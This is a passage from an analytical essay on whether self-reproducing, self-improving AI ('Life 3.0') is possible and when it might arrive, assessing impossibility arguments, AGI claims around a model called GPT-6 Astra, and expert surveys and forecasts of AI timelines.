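They support the second premise with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is:

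(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

The average wealth of a huge crowd of players therefore grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their money, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to one player. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is about $13,000 because a few players become extremely rich.

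Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar weakness. Training fits a model to past examples, and the theory behind it guarantees good results only if new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. They argue that human life never meets this condition.

But the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a model will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation. It does so without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so a machine may not need one either. Engineers also don't need a complete model of the brain to build something equally capable, since evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Landgrebe and Smith's argument against copying a brain particle by particle is more convincing, because nobody can measure the state of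 roughly 10²⁶ particles. However, AI companies aren't trying to copy brains this way.

The most technical argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions:

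1. Dr Ingenia can sample human situations and the behaviour that followed, and can use any learning method. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance.
2. Anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, either a short program predicts every label in a set of data, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which.
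3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
4. So learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable too.

The standard in the first step is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The program A has to satisfy:

Probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε

If 5 out of 100 possible responses would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program only needs to beat that by a small margin, ε. If even this were impossible, there would be no hope of building human-level AI. In the paper's abstract, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

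In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap in the second step. Perfect-vs-Chance covers any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data that a cryptographer has scrambled. To solve it, Dr Ingenia's method would have to work on all such data, but she needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of the game. Guerzhoy concludes that the proof shows only that some things are too hard to learn, which computer scientists already knew.

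He demonstrates the gap by applying the proof to a different task. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, yet a neural network did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

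Repairing the proof would take a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Another approach would be to prove that some important part of human behaviour is unlearnable. The part must be important because some failures to predict behaviour don't reflect on a program's intelligence. For example, no program could learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The question remains open, and the way to answer it is to try to build a program that learns human behaviour.

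### Arguments that it is far off

The techno-skeptics' remarks that Tegmark reported are hard to test. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars has no date attached, and Rodney Brooks's certainty that Life 3.0 would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime could take decades to fail. But on 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, which he has reviewed every year since. Most of them name a year before which something will not happen. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives the position in the summer of 2026:

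| Prediction | Not before | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robots in service that carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
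| A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | No laboratory demonstration |
| An AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Still open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | 2050 | Still open |

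This is a good record on robots, and in several cases Brooks now thinks he was too optimistic. But such a record is easy to keep, because a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year can't be proved wrong by anything that happens later. Brooks also judges his own predictions, and he allows himself what he calls "hemming and hawing" when a technology arrives in a different form from the one promised. He says, for instance, that Waymo's taxis are not truly driverless because remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. He has relaxed his definition of driverless for his 50-city prediction, which makes it easier to prove him wrong, and he still expects to be right.

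His list has much less on intellectual work. He thought a chatbot that could keep track of a long conversation might reach users in 2025, which was about right. He also expected the popular press to run stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but deep learning is still the basis of every leading AI model. Nothing on the list concerns writing software or proving theorems, where AI has advanced furthest. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that robots improve slowly, but very little evidence about how fast the rest of AI improves.

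Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack a good model of how the physical world behaves. He has been trying to build systems that learn such a model from video, and he has said that a different approach might reach that level within about a decade.

One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model's errors accumulate. If each step of a task has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and one mistake ruins everything, the chance of completing 100 steps is:

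0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

At 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing without an error is about 1 in 23,000. Agents would almost always fail at such long tasks if they never noticed their mistakes, but they can run tests and go back, as Verkor's chip-design agents did. Errors are still a serious problem, since OpenAI's agents cannot finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. However, their success rate on such tasks more than doubled between March and October, and they can now do some jobs that would take a skilled person a few days.

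Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers repeatedly mistake success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence and underestimate the common sense that people use without noticing. She has since focused particularly on how models get their answers, because a model can pass a test by an unintended shortcut.

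Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. The essay also describes a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. How much this matters depends on the job. Whether a chip works doesn't depend on how its designer arrived at the layout, but misplaced confidence is a fault in a researcher who has to decide which result to believe.

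### Whether general intelligence is one thing

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. He thought human minds were also specialised, for the life people lead. He expected engineers to build many kinds of machine mind, each good at some things and poor at others.

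Comparisons of intelligence can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. A machine that did better than people at every kind of intellectual work would be more capable overall, however the kinds were weighted. If it did better at some kinds and worse at others, as AI does in 2026, the answer would depend on the weights. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* mentions OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's remark that leading models can solve complex mathematical problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems".

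Kelly was right about this unevenness, but he did not foresee how much a single training method would cover. His argument also barely weakens Tegmark's, because a lineage of machines could divide the work among specialised systems, as a company does among its staff, and none of them would need general intelligence.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had a different reason to doubt that machines could match human ability. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver brakes at the right moment without consulting a rule. Anyone who tried to write such a rule would need further rules about when to ignore it, and more about when to ignore those. The AI programs of the time depended on rules that programmers wrote, so he expected them to fail at anything that needed skill or common sense.

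Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. Modern neural networks avoid the problem because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Dreyfus later thought networks were more promising, though he doubted they would generalise as people do unless they had human-like bodies and needs.

Landgrebe and Smith now make the stronger claim that machines will never have practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides most human behaviour, because no suitable training data could ever exist. It is hard to justify ruling out such data forever, since the simulated robots in Gupta's experiments had to learn to move from scratch and produced their own data by practising. Real robots can practise too, though more slowly and at greater risk of breaking something.

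### The claim that it has already arrived

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Earlier that year he had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there. Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also announced that AGI had arrived.

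OpenAI's position was less definite than this sounds. The launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described AGI as a very poorly defined term at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

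AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Whether their claims are true therefore depends on which definition one picks.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra probably does not qualify. By the company's figures, it scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't show how well people would have done, but a system that fails more than half of a set of office workflows is unlikely to outperform people at most work. Astra also has no body, and much valuable work is physical.

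ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test gives players an unfamiliar game without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The human baseline is the median number of moves taken by those who completed each level, from a test of about 500 members of the public. Earlier in 2026, no model from the biggest AI companies had scored even 1 per cent, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

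Astra scored 99.9 per cent on its best run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a similar run, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In these runs, OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 per cent. That score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. But 99.9 per cent seems a fair measure of what Astra can do, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

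ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could solve the games, and now accepts that this was wrong. The result also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail tests with genuinely new material. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

Other evaluators were less impressed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised OpenAI for changing several published figures around the launch. They blamed the changes on repeating tests with small adjustments to find the highest score. The rise in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6 per cent in a draft to 99.9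 per cent on the website, has a simple explanation. ARC Prize lists both scores, for different effort settings, though OpenAI still chose to advertise the higher one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called them "deeply flawed imitators" in a talk in October 2025. In Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the new model impressive and felt vindicated by how it played games. Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game's objects and rules, and Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of this kind. The notes support his view, but Astra devised its notation during the games, which weakens the case that engineers have to build such models in.

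Marcus still rejects the claim that AGI has arrived. In 2024 he made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks, ranging from mastering a new video game to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. They proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two. That is far short of the standard, but nearly all people would also fall short, since very few could write a prizewinning book. The list is a better test of whether AI can match the best people in many fields than of whether it can match an ordinary person.

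### From impossibility to reliability

The developments of 2026 have most weakened the view that machines are centuries away from difficult intellectual work. On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, a more capable internal model found the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

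A proof of this kind also avoids the usual complaint about AI test results, that models may have seen the answers. Landgrebe and Smith raise it about SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model kept getting wrong and found serious flaws in 59 per cent, including tests that rejected correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith count these flaws against the models too, but rejecting correct answers makes a model's score too low. Neither problem affects the Navier–Stokes result, because nobody had published a solution to memorise and the computer checks every step.

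None of this affects the arguments from Gödel's theorem and computational complexity, because neither predicts which theorems a machine will fail to prove. The problem with both is in their premises. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that a proof follows fixed rules, while their thesis concerns open-ended situations. But they concede in a footnote that language models are very effective at software engineering if people review the output carefully. This concession shifts the dispute from whether the models can do the work to how much checking they need.

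Marcus has come to a similar view. He calls the robustness of Astra's abilities the key question and expects Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer. The evidence from inside the AI companies mostly fits this, since people there still make most of the judgements that no test can check. TasteVal is a partial exception, because a model chose experiments better than the experts did, though people had chosen the questions.

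Doubts about physical skill have also held up, and Brooks's predictions are the best evidence for them. Both weaknesses matter more for Life 3.0 than for office software. A company can pay someone to review an agent's code or free a stuck robot. Machines operating without humans would have to find their own mistakes and repair their own factories, including the ones that build their successors.

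## When researchers expect it

Tegmark wrote in 2017 that many researchers thought Life 3.0 might arrive during the coming century, perhaps even in our lifetime. The Scientific American extract cites no survey for this. His book mentions informal polls that asked researchers when human-level AI would arrive, held at two meetings his institute organised, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The median answers were around the middle of this century, though some people thought it would take hundreds of years.

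The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their questionnaire appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

None of these questions were about machines that design or build their own hardware. Tegmark may be right in arguing that human-level AI could lead to such machines, but he attributed to researchers a forecast that nobody had asked them to make.

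Most forecasts about AI concern one of four milestones:

1. Human-level AI, which can do the intellectual work people do, about as well.
2. Automated AI research, in which AI can develop better AI without human researchers.
3. Automation of all labour, when machines can do every job, including physical ones.
4. Self-reproducing industry, in which machines build and maintain the factories, robots and chips that make more machines.

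They need not arrive in this order, since an AI system might be excellent at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. Only the fourth would meet the building condition for full Life 3.0, and none requires machines to choose their own goals.

### Surveys since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of large surveys. It writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences, and according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in that round matched those of 2016 and 2022. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent:

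| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Korzekwa and colleagues give the figures for 2022 and 2023. The last row comes from a survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

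For the "every task" column, AI Impacts asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, although people often quote the column as a forecast of that. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, so a system that could prove theorems but not mend a pump would fail. These dates therefore belong to the third milestone.

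The dates in the two columns were 104 years apart in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. They should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to adoption, since businesses would have to install the machines, not just have access to them. That would be a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't fit the question AI Impacts asked, which was when machines could fully automate occupations, whether or not businesses had installed them.

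The wording is a more likely cause of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may be more cautious than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large but think definitions and wording may contribute. If a change of wording can move the answer by half a century, most respondents probably have no firm date in mind.

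The statistics matter too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a 20 per cent chance within 50 years and says nothing about later dates. If the probability keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 50 per cent after 125 years. If the chance is instead the same in every year that the event has not yet happened, the wait is:

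50 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 155 years

The researcher gave the same answers in both cases, so the extra 30 years come entirely from the analyst's choice of curve. Dates as distant as 2098 are especially sensitive to that choice.

The latest sample also has weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 per cent of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

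The surveys' wording stayed nearly constant, so the change over time is more informative than any single date. The date for every task moved by about a year between 2016 and 2022, then by 18 years between 2022 and the end of 2024. Forecasters who had considered all the evidence would not keep revising in one direction, so the surveys suggest that researchers were repeatedly surprised.

### Forecasts made in 2026

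The most careful recent panel still expects human-level AI (AGI) to take decades. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

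The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The condition makes 2050 sound earlier than it is. If one person held all the median views, the overall chance by 2050 would be:

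0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

The overall chance would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the panel's 50 and 75 per cent figures, which suggests a date around 2057.

Researchers gave much earlier dates in an October poll by the news site Cybernews. Of the 103 questioned, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll used a looser definition of AGI, requiring only that a system handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Even so, 52 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Asked about AI that helps to create better versions of itself with little human involvement, 26 per cent thought it already existed and 21 per cent expected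 it within two years. The sample was small, but the answers show that researchers disagree widely even about what AI can do now.

Forecasting markets fell between the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found early in 2026 that the markets' central estimates were in the 2030s, and so were those of models that extrapolate from growth in computing power.

People at the AI companies have focused on automated research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman has said the company may miss that goal.

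The earliest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They meant, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

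### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

A simple model that the project published in August shows how sensitive such forecasts are. It predicts when an earlier milestone, the automated coder, will be reached. That happens when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up.

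At twice normal speed the gain is 1, and at 20 times it is 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes:

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Other starting values that appear in the same post give quite different dates:

| Present speed-up | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | September 2027 |
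| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The model assumes that the gain keeps growing exponentially, and the table varies only the speed and the starting point.

By November the project had several methods for forecasting the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, and their central dates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The biggest influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Under the project's August model, such a large AI-driven speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. Lifland and colleagues were right to revise a model that had failed so badly. But they could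 not establish why it had failed, and they warned that their hurried post might contain errors.

Anthropic removed METR's most important evidence, which makes the revision harder to assess. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, but she agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are overreacting.

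Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best case for later dates. Forecasters often extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests, which can be scored automatically. Naam compares those trends with OpenAI's records of real work. He finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario implied.

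Real work is the better test in principle, because it includes unclear instructions and goals that change halfway through, but a shift towards harder tasks could hide some of the progress. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon work alone for months, though a few months of data from one company are weak evidence about 2028.

Forecasters also disagreed about acceleration before METR's estimate appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, a threefold speed-up. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

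Some of these forecasters have something to gain. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI needs a great deal of money for chips and data centres. Both companies look more valuable if investors believe their models will soon build better ones. The Hindustan Times article also notes that a market leader would benefit if everyone else slowed down, though it judges Anthropic's leaders sincere. The AI Futures Project has no models to sell, but it campaigns for a pause, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to people who publish their assumptions and later check their results.

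The table sorts the main forecasts by milestone:

| Milestone | Forecaster | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Human-level AI | Cybernews poll, October 2026 | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 47% say it exists or is at most two years away |
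| Human-level AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Automated AI research | Jack Clark, 2026 | Creates its own successor unaided | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Automated AI research | OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Automated AI research | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose it over the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
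| Automation of all labour | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Automation of all labour | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Self-reproducing industry | No survey | | |

The last row, which matters most for Life 3.0, is empty. The closest forecast is from Farmer and Belin, who in 1990 expected new, artificial forms of life within 50 to 100 years, or between 2040 and 2090. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect AI to direct human workers first, followed by self-reproducing factories, which would lead to machines that build things atom by atom, but they give no dates.

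### How good the forecasters have been

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

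Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, included his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests.

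The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

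Todd's suggested rule is that what company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. OpenAI's goal was 18 months away in September 2026, so the same ratio would give a date between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule comes from short forecasts made during one period of fast progress, so it may not hold for longer forecasts.

These misses are also not independent, because a single advance in training can raise scores on many tests at once. Ten forecasts that underestimated progress may reflect only one or two surprises. Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were 13 points too low on a computer-use test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. People who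 follow AI closely can apparently predict next year's scores fairly well, at least on tests that already exist.

The AI Futures Project has made mistakes in the other direction. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, and by August to between 70 and 90 per cent, which is a good record for such an extreme forecast.

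The project's dates have changed a lot, though. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and three months later he thought 2027 likely. Forecasts should change with the evidence, but a date that moves by a year or more within a few months could easily move again.

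Todd's scoring covers benchmarks, mathematics, revenue and the use of AI at work. It includes no forecasts about robots, chip factories or construction, so it gives no direct reason to move those dates earlier. The most relevant forecasts it covers are about the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the transformation of the world others predicted has not happened yet.

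AI can learn to do a task without replacing the people who do it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted that computers would take over the reading of medical scans from radiologists within about five years. AI did learn to read scans, and Hinton says US regulators have approved around a hundred systems that do it, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In an interview that Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes, he gave two reasons why his forecast was wrong. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to anyone.

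The second mistake is a real risk when forecasting the later milestones. Someone who thinks of factory work as assembling parts will expect robots to take it over sooner than someone who has watched a technician work out why a machine has stopped.

### From automated research to self-reproducing industry

Even the AI Futures Project's model, the most detailed of those above, leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, made a rough correction for this in August. Halstead assumed that AI better than top experts at virtually every intellectual task would follow the automated coder within two years, five years, ten years or with no time limit, and gave these four possibilities equal weight. The correction still covers only intellectual work and gives no date for a self-reproducing factory.

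No survey gives the delays between automated research and self-reproducing industry either, so the delays in the example below are assumed. The example starts when research is automated, either in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues predict, or in 2030 or 2040 if progress is slower.

The second step is robots that can do skilled factory, construction and repair work. This could take two years if AI learned to control existing machines very quickly and factories converted at once, but twenty would better fit Brooks's record of predictions about robots. The third step is machines that can reproduce the whole chip supply chain. This could take three years if robots copied existing plants very quickly, or thirty allowing for thousands of specialised suppliers, failed attempts and some government resistance.

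| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Robots can do the skilled physical work | 2 years later | 6 years later | 20 years later |
| Machines can reproduce the chip supply chain | 3 years later | 10 years later | 30 years later |
| Self-reproducing industry | 2032 | 2046 | 2090 |

The first date has a range of 13 years and the last has a range of 58. Knowing exactly when AI research would be automated would still leave a range of 45 years.

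Adding up all the fast cases and all the slow ones exaggerates the spread, because a slow first step might precede a quick second one. If the three steps were independent, their ranges of 13, 18 and 27 years would combine very roughly as:

√(13² + 18² + 27²) ≈ 35 years

But they are probably not independent, because better AI would help with both robots and chips, and a government that restricted one might restrict the others. The true range should therefore lie between 35 and 58 years.

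The steps could also overlap. If engineers worked on robots and chip plants at the same time, only the longer delay would count, and the dates would be 2030, 2040 and 2070. This assumption is optimistic, since robots would have to do much of the work in the chip plants.

All of these dates fall within Tegmark's century, which ends in 2117. His claim was cautious enough to survive a good deal of delay. The example does assume that every step eventually succeeds, however. If each had an 80 per cent chance of happening this century, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be:

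0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

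## Whether it would matter

Someone could accept that Life 3.0 is possible, and might even arrive this century, but still see no reason to think about it now. Critics have argued that it is too far off to plan for, that discussing it distracts from harms AI already causes, and that institutions will keep any change slow enough to manage. A few people argue instead that nothing important would be lost if machines replaced humanity. Their argument fits poorly with the others because they welcome an outcome that the other critics consider remote or avoidable.

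### Too far off to plan for

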